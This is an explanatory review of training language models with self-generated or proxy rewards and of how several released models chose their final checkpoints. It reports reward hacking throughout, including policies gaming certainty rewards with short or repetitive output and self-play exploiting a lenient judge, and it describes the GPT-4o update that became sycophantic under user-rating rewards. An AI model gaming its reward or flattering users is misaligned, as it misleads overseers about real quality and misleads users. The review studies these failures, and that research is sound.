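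A majority vote can produce a wrong label because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because a small sample favors a different answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two errors in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If a problem has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time, the other answer wins 27% of nine-vote samples but only about 5% of 65-vote samples. More votes therefore make the label more reliable when the most likely answer is right, but raise its error rate from 73% to about 95% when that answer is wrong. The team's method updates more cautiously when votes are split, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It can't correct a confident wrong majority because it can't distinguish one from a confident right majority.

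### How a 60% answer grows toward 100%

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what each update does to the majority answer's share, p. With a KL penalty of weight β relative to the current policy, the best policy for that round's votes has

new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the odds of the majority answer grow 2.7-fold at every update. For the two-answer problem above, assuming enough votes to find the favorite each time, the results in percent are:

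| Updates | Average reward | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 92 | 92 | 8 |
| 3 | 97 | 97 | 3 |
| 4 | 99 | 99 | 1 |

The reward is the same in both cases, so they look identical in the training log. A real update covers only part of this distance. When He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% at the first step to more than 98% by step 50.

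They proved that training on majority votes eventually makes the policy give only the answer it favored at the start, provided the majority answer never changes and every update makes progress. Training sharpens the model's initial distribution and adds no new knowledge. For most certainty rewards they only sketch a proof, and the sketch doesn't apply to self-certainty. Self-certainty rewards token distributions that are far from uniform, so a likelier response doesn't always earn a higher reward.

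The sharpening argument is incomplete because it treats each problem separately, as the paper's results show. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the accuracy of its single answers rose to 68.1%. The original model's majority vote over 1,024 answers was right only 50.8% of the time. If each problem's answers had only moved to their initial majority, accuracy could not have exceeded 50.8%, so training on some problems must have changed the answers to others.

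### The rise, the fall and what sets the timing

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked as well as training on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell.

Certainty rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities favors short responses, so the model learned to write very little. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 50-token response scores 0.005. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty declined slowly, and under some settings it stayed level but barely improved the model.

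In one extreme test, the team kept the first round of votes fixed for 1,024 updates. The reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on three benchmarks dropped to zero, an overshoot loss of more than 100%.

Tuning mostly changed when training collapsed. Runs with 32 responses per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole epoch. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps. Combining the most stable settings delayed it until around step 1,000, after roughly four epochs.

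Both tuning and the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, affect when collapse occurs. Tuning moved one model's collapse from before step 180 to about step 1,000, while seven models under identical settings collapsed between steps 14 and 195. The paper's conclusion that the prior determines the timing, rather than engineering choices, is too strong. The evidence does support the claim that tuning seldom prevents collapse.

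### The model collapse step

If models with better-placed confidence last longer, the time to collapse might indicate which model is worth ordinary training with true answers. He et al. train each candidate on its own votes and record the first step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards match those that true answers would give, which they call the model collapse step. To save computation, they make the collapse happen sooner by making a separate update for each problem in a batch.

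Among the seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from one epoch of ordinary training. The timing of collapse predicted this gain better than the gap between a model's accuracy with 256 attempts and with one. The team estimates that measuring this timing for all seven models took 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for the full training runs.

Seven models is a small sample. The formula for the measure also compares every reward with the true reward, although the paper presents the measure as needing no true answers. A team without true answers could instead count how often unrelated problems get the same final answer, but He and colleagues didn't test that substitute. Stopping at the collapse step would also be too late, because nearly every reward is wrong by then.

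### Why very small training sets survived

Training set size made a sharper difference than most other settings. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repetitions.

One suggestion is that a model trained on a few problems learns isolated facts about them without changing its general behavior. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had moved only 0.057 nats from the reference model, and the one trained on 512 had moved about twice as far. GRPO probably also limits the drift, because once all the responses to a problem agree, they get the same reward and the problem no longer changes the policy. The 32-problem run visited each problem 600 times, compared with about 38 times in the 512-problem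 run, so its responses agreed early and training more or less stopped on its own.

Training on a small set was safe even when the model's majority answers were wrong. The team picked 32 such problems, and accuracy on two outside competitions still improved. This may be because early gains come largely from learning the expected output format, as earlier work cited by He and colleagues had argued, and a wrong answer can teach format as well as a right one.

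### Coupling between problems

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the harm from adding problems to parameters that all the problems share. Sharpening each problem separately can't explain this harm.

In Ding's mathematical model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The trained model's leaning on each problem is the sum of a number specific to that problem and a number shared by all problems. The shared number represents anything that moves all answers together, such as a formatting habit or a tendency toward a particular value. With N problems, each problem-specific number gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared number gets all of it.

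Suppose the model answers plus 60% of the time on half of the problems and minus 60% of the time on the other half. The two halves' pulls on the shared number cancel. Now suppose chance shifts every problem two points toward plus, so the first half gives plus 62% of the time and the second half gives minus only 58% of the time. With three votes per problem, a problem that gives plus with probability p has an average pull of p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is +0.057 for the first half and −0.039 for the second, so the net pull is toward plus and the shift grows. If both halves had started at 90%, a one-point shift toward plus would give pulls of +0.067 and −0.076, and the shift would shrink. Small shifts grow when the starting percentage is below 79% and shrink when it is above.

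It becomes a race. Each problem sharpens toward its own answer and eventually gets past 79%, but more problems make this slower and give the shared nudge longer to grow. Collapse follows when

λ² · N · G > about 2.6

where λ is the strength of the shared number's effect and G depends on initial confidence. For problems that start at 62%, G is 0.51, so with λ = 0.1 the limit is about 510 problems. Ding's simulations put it at 536. Doubling λ cuts the limit to roughly a quarter.

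Ding then trained a small Transformer to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One version computed its output so that swapping the groups always reversed the answer, which removes any bias shared by all problems. It never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that shared bias causes collapse, at least in a toy task.

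The theory predicted collapse poorly. Ding used measurements of each network before self-training to predict whether most runs in a condition would collapse. The predictions were right for 71% of conditions, while always guessing "collapse" would have been right for 73%. They ranked risky runs above safe ones fairly well, but their average collapse probability was 46%, and 71% of runs collapsed. In one network for which the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared nudge, 17 of 42 runs collapsed anyway. This is partly because the coupling changes as the network learns.

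Ding also tried adding a bonus for keeping the pooled answers balanced between plus and minus. A strong enough bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on an arbitrary, balanced rule. Ding hasn't tested any of this on a pretrained language model, so coupling is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for He and colleagues' threshold.

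### What a few true labels buy

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes. Performance rose and then fell, as usual, and the votes became less accurate before the sharp drop. When the researchers left out the problems on which the vote was wrong, training stayed stable. Wrong self-labels therefore seem to be the main cause of collapse, but identifying them required the true answers.

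If only some prompts can be given true labels, the most useful labels are those that would change the training signal most. Suppose five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer, so majority voting would reward them. If the other three are all correct, the true label makes GRPO reinforce those three and discourage the five, the reverse of what it would have done. If none of the eight is correct, they all earn zero reward, so the label stops GRPO from reinforcing the wrong answer but gives it nothing to learn from.

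The team's method, CARE, estimates this value before buying. One small classifier uses the model's internal states, the response lengths and the spread of votes to predict whether a vote is right, and the method keeps the most reliable 10% to 25% of problems with their self-labels. A second classifier ranks the rest by how much a true label would change the signal. CARE buys labels for the top-ranked problems, up to 20% of all problems, and drops the others. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

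| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Self-labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels chosen at random, the rest self-labels | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true labels chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Getting outside labels for randomly chosen problems did not help, because the wrong self-labels on the other problems still harmed training. Training on only the outside labels worked better than mixing them with self-labels, under every selection rule tested. Some of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding self-labels. With a 40% labeling budget, CARE matched full labeling on the smallest model.

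The table probably understates the danger of stopping late, because its scores seem to come from each run's best checkpoint. Wang and colleagues say they aim for the best checkpoint of the run, and the self-label scores are far above the starting scores even though those runs collapsed. Finding that checkpoint required benchmarks with known answers.

These results also cast doubt on the model collapse step as a predictor of how much a model will gain from ordinary training. He et al. found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed well before the 1.7-billion-parameter one, so it should gain less. In these results it gained 26.4 points, more than twice the smaller model's 11.8.

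### When no answer can be checked

Voting rarely works for preference tasks, because responses such as letters of condolence have no final answer to compare. He et al. note that many general tasks lack a suitable criterion for voting, and they exclude general self-rewarding methods from their study. Certainty rewards can be computed for any text, but nothing suggests that the letter most predictable to the model is the kindest.

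The closest substitute for outside labels is the model's own judgment of its responses, which works when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. He and colleagues had models build arithmetic expressions that reach a target number and then verify their own attempts. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 but recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that, without such an easy check, a judge with no reference answer measures plausibility rather than correctness, and a model trained by self-play learns to exploit the difference. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%, but this remedy only works for questions with one right answer.

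Coupling could well be stronger in preference tasks, though nobody has measured it. Almost any reply could be longer or more flattering, so training can reward these habits across the whole prompt set. Using a small prompt set may also offer less protection, because free-form responses never match exactly and the training signal wouldn't run out as it does in mathematics.

The same pattern occurs with a reward model trained on real preferences. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counseling and creative writing, and results on outside benchmarks eventually declined while the reward model's score kept rising. Training lasted longer and gave better results when a second language model periodically read the responses and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. Explicit criteria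 also help judges. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that rubrics made every model tested more resistant to tricks of tone and formatting.

Selective labeling is the idea most worth carrying over. But CARE's calculation counts correct responses, and one person's choice between two letters is a much noisier label than the answer to an equation. The failure of random labels is the more useful warning, because it means that a team that adds a few human comparisons to a large pool of self-judged ones may get no benefit from them. Such a team should first try training on the human comparisons alone.

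## How published training runs chose their final checkpoint

Developers of released models also had to decide when to stop training without a ground-truth reward. A few have described what they monitored instead, how they chose a checkpoint, and what they learned afterwards.

### Saving the preference reward for the end

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ran for 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the reward came from rules that checked answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, plus a bonus for reasoning in a single language. DeepSeek added preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that using them for longer may lead to reward hacking.

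To build the helpfulness reward model, the DeepSeek team had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of training responses four times in random order. The team kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. Despite these precautions, when the team trained a policy on this reward, the reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse.

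Codeforces was a useful check because its scores depend on whether a program passes its tests, not on how helpful the response sounds. But a drop in coding ability doesn't show when helpfulness peaks, which could be earlier or later. DeepSeek gives no rule for choosing 400 steps and doesn't compare that length with a shorter or longer phase.

The company was willing to train much longer with rule-based rewards. It trained a sister model, R1-Zero, with only rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, 26 times as many as in R1's preference phase. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

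R1's last stage raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6% and its Codeforces rating from 1746 to 2029, so the finished model showed no sign of the earlier damage. These gains cover all 1,700 steps, so we don't know how much the last 400 contributed. A week after release, R1 tied for first in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The votes support the decision to release the model, but we can't tell from them whether 300 or 600 steps would have been better than 400.

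### A held-out score from the same reward model

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon with eight training stages. The recipe also puts the preference reward last, to give the policy less time to exploit it. In that stage, the policy trained against Skywork, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. A penalty lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only if those scores were positive.

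Every five steps, the team scored the policy's responses to prompts from Arena-Hard, which were not in the training set. The scores came from the same Skywork model that supplied the training reward, so they couldn't reveal errors in that reward. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29 and gives no rule for choosing it.

Better evidence came from a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which compared the policy's Arena-Hard answers from before and after the stage with those of an older GPT-4 model. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. The stage clearly helped by this judge's standards, but the comparison covers only its start and iteration 29, so it doesn't show how close that checkpoint was to the peak.

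Training on all the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. The team then removed examples with missing, empty or degenerate responses, which left 75,815 of 112,052. When it tried prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, so the team left the HelpSteer3 prompts out of the final run.

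The reasons for stopping were clearer in some of the earlier stages:

| Stage | Training signal | Checkpoint kept | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Step 3,799 of 7,112 | Held-out scores had leveled off |
| Coding | Program tests | Step 33 | Highest score on a coding benchmark |
| Instruction following | Programmed checks and a language-model judge | Step 90, the last | End of the step budget, with reward still rising |
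| General tool use | Programmed checks | Step 68 | None |
| Preference training | Reward model | Iteration 29 | None |

In supervised fine-tuning, the training loss kept falling long after the benchmark scores leveled off, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have meant training for almost twice as long with no clear benefit. In the coding stage, the team reported its gain on the same benchmark it used to choose the checkpoint, which probably overstates the gain slightly.

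Step counts don't transfer between recipes because the number of responses per step varies. DeepSeek's 400 steps used about 205,000 responses, if it kept its earlier batch size of 512, while Rufus-Air's 90 steps of instruction-following training used about 369,000.

### When users approved and testers had doubts

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

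The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a flattering answer gains 1 point of user feedback but loses 2 points of the main reward. If user feedback has 20% of the weight and the main reward has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 1.4 points. Now suppose three changes each shift another 20% of the weight to user feedback. Flattery lowers the total by 0.8 points after one change and by 0.2 after two, but raises it by 0.4 after all three. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, because flattery would still lower the total in every test.

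None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, so the expert testers' doubts were the only warning. OpenAI launched because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Those signals came from an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model. The test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' choices between answers. If people like being agreed with, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the model then scores better on the test. User approval, like any other proxy reward, can therefore keep rising after real quality has peaked.

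Ratings also reflect users' immediate reactions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages an impulsive plan, then decide a month later that it was bad advice.

Falling user approval is more informative than rising approval. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a team can reasonably reject a checkpoint because users dislike it, but needs other evidence before keeping one that they like.

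OpenAI blames the combination of changes in this case. It has published no curve of quality during training, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained for too many steps or whether an earlier checkpoint would have been acceptable.

Within a week of the rollback, OpenAI promised changes to its review process. It would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It was also adding sycophancy evaluations, planned to give hands-on testing more weight, and proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try a model before release. OpenAI made these promises too early to know how well the changes would work.

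### Ranking, merging and trying out checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI explains its choices more fully in *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers two kinds of open model. Think models reason at length before answering, and Instruct models answer directly.

The team used DPO for preference training and controlled the amount of optimization by varying the number of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data hurt or didn't help. Scores on a mathematics competition were still rising when the other two began to fall, so no single dataset size was best for all three. The team tried different combinations of dataset size and learning rate and kept the one that scored best on its development benchmarks. The final datasets had different mixtures and were larger, with 200,000 pairs for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct, so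 75,000 to 100,000 pairs isn't a general limit.

Varying the dataset size takes a separate run for each size, whereas saving checkpoints takes only one run. But each separate run can complete its learning-rate schedule, so the team compares finished models instead of interrupted ones.

The team sometimes passed over the checkpoint with the highest score. For Instruct, it limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected responses in chat data to 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores, especially in mathematics, but in informal hands-on "vibe tests", testers almost always preferred the shorter answers. Reinforcement learning also went more smoothly from this model, while runs that started from a higher-scoring model without the length limit tended to become unstable or get worse sooner.

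To choose the final Instruct model, the team:

1. Ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the highest average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in hands-on tests.
2. Ranked the resulting checkpoints by average benchmark score.
3. Broke ties by giving more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't raise the score.
4. Tried the models by hand to look for problems that the benchmarks had missed.

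An average can hide a large loss in one area. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage, in percent:

| Benchmark | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

Reinforcement learning erased 36% of the AlpacaEval gain from DPO. The team may reasonably have accepted this loss in exchange for much better performance in mathematics, but a team building a chat assistant might have preferred an earlier checkpoint.

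For the supervised Think model, the team merged the weights of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. The team chose the candidates by benchmark scores and hands-on tests.

Stopping early can also mean missing further gains. The team first released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%, and performance was still improving when the team ran out of computing power. Most of the training problems had answers that a program could check, so this result doesn't justify training three times as long on a learned preference reward.

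Mixing several kinds of task seems to have helped. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on instruction following, its AlpacaEval score fell as its instruction-following score rose. Training on a mixture that included chat, with a language model judging the answers, kept both scores high. Mixed training earned less reward in each area than specialized training, but its benchmark results were similar or better.

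The Olmo 3 team removed the KL penalty and reports that this didn't cause over-optimization. In its predecessor, *Tulu 3* (2024), however, weaker penalties let the model drift further from its starting point, and average scores usually fell, even though the rewards came from checkable answers. In one setting, the model that drifted furthest scored highest. High KL divergence was therefore a useful warning sign, but choosing the checkpoint still required measuring quality.

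### Rules from smaller research runs

*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared the starting model and five later checkpoints on 150 development examples, and chose the checkpoint from step 100 because it was best on all five measures of quality. The paper reports making this choice before running the final test on a separate set of 945 examples, so the final scores did not affect it.

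*BuggyMLE* (2026), which trains models to repair machine learning code, also chose its checkpoints by held-out score. On easy tasks, the score peaked at step 150, and the researchers discarded the 50 training steps that followed. On hard tasks, they kept the checkpoint from step 400, before a late collapse.

Another option is to report results for two checkpoints. *Budget Internalization* (2026) evaluated both the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and the last one, at step 300. Its main finding held for both in all 18 runs, so the finding doesn't depend on which of the two is used. This doesn't show which checkpoint is better.

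*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. The developers first suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers, but the collapse returned after they doubled the limit, and they concluded that the reward was at fault. The developers say the two measures separated at step 1,302, but their figures show that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. Keeping the checkpoint from step 500 would have avoided the loss, even without knowing its cause.

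All four projects could score outputs on held-out tasks during training. Preference training has no equally direct measure.

### How often reports leave out the rule

Of the four large releases discussed here, only Olmo 3 has a stated rule for choosing the final checkpoint. DeepSeek explains why its preference phase was short but not why it lasted 400 steps. Chang and colleagues give no reason for choosing iteration 29, and OpenAI doesn't say how many checkpoints it considered or how long it trained.

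Four releases are too few to estimate how common this is. But Chang and colleagues, whose own report is more detailed than most, also complain that most post-training recipes leave out details that other teams would need. A useful account would state how many checkpoints the team compared, what it measured on each, and whether it used fresh prompts for the final scores.

### Which practices have evidence behind them

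Several practices recur in these reports, but developers have tested only some of them, either by comparing results with and without the practice or by measuring what happens when training goes too far.

| Practice | Used for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a checkable skill that the preference reward doesn't measure | DeepSeek-R1, Rufus-Air | Revealed damage to coding or instruction following |
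| Limiting the amount of preference data | Olmo 3 | More pairs eventually hurt or didn't help on two benchmarks |
| Mixing kinds of task and reward | Olmo 3 | Prevented the fall in chat scores seen with one kind of task |
| Limiting length differences before reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 | Later training was steadier |
| Filtering prompts | Rufus-Air | Unfiltered prompts caused damage, though the team gives no figures for it |
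| Putting the preference reward last | DeepSeek-R1, Rufus-Air | Reported only; neither team describes a test of another order |
| Merging checkpoints | Olmo 3 | Reported only |
| Trying models by hand | Olmo 3, GPT-4o | Testers were right about GPT-4o, but nobody reports how often such warnings are wrong |
| Stopping when a step or compute budget runs out | Rufus-Air, Olmo 3 | Reported only; for Olmo 3 Think, further training still helped |
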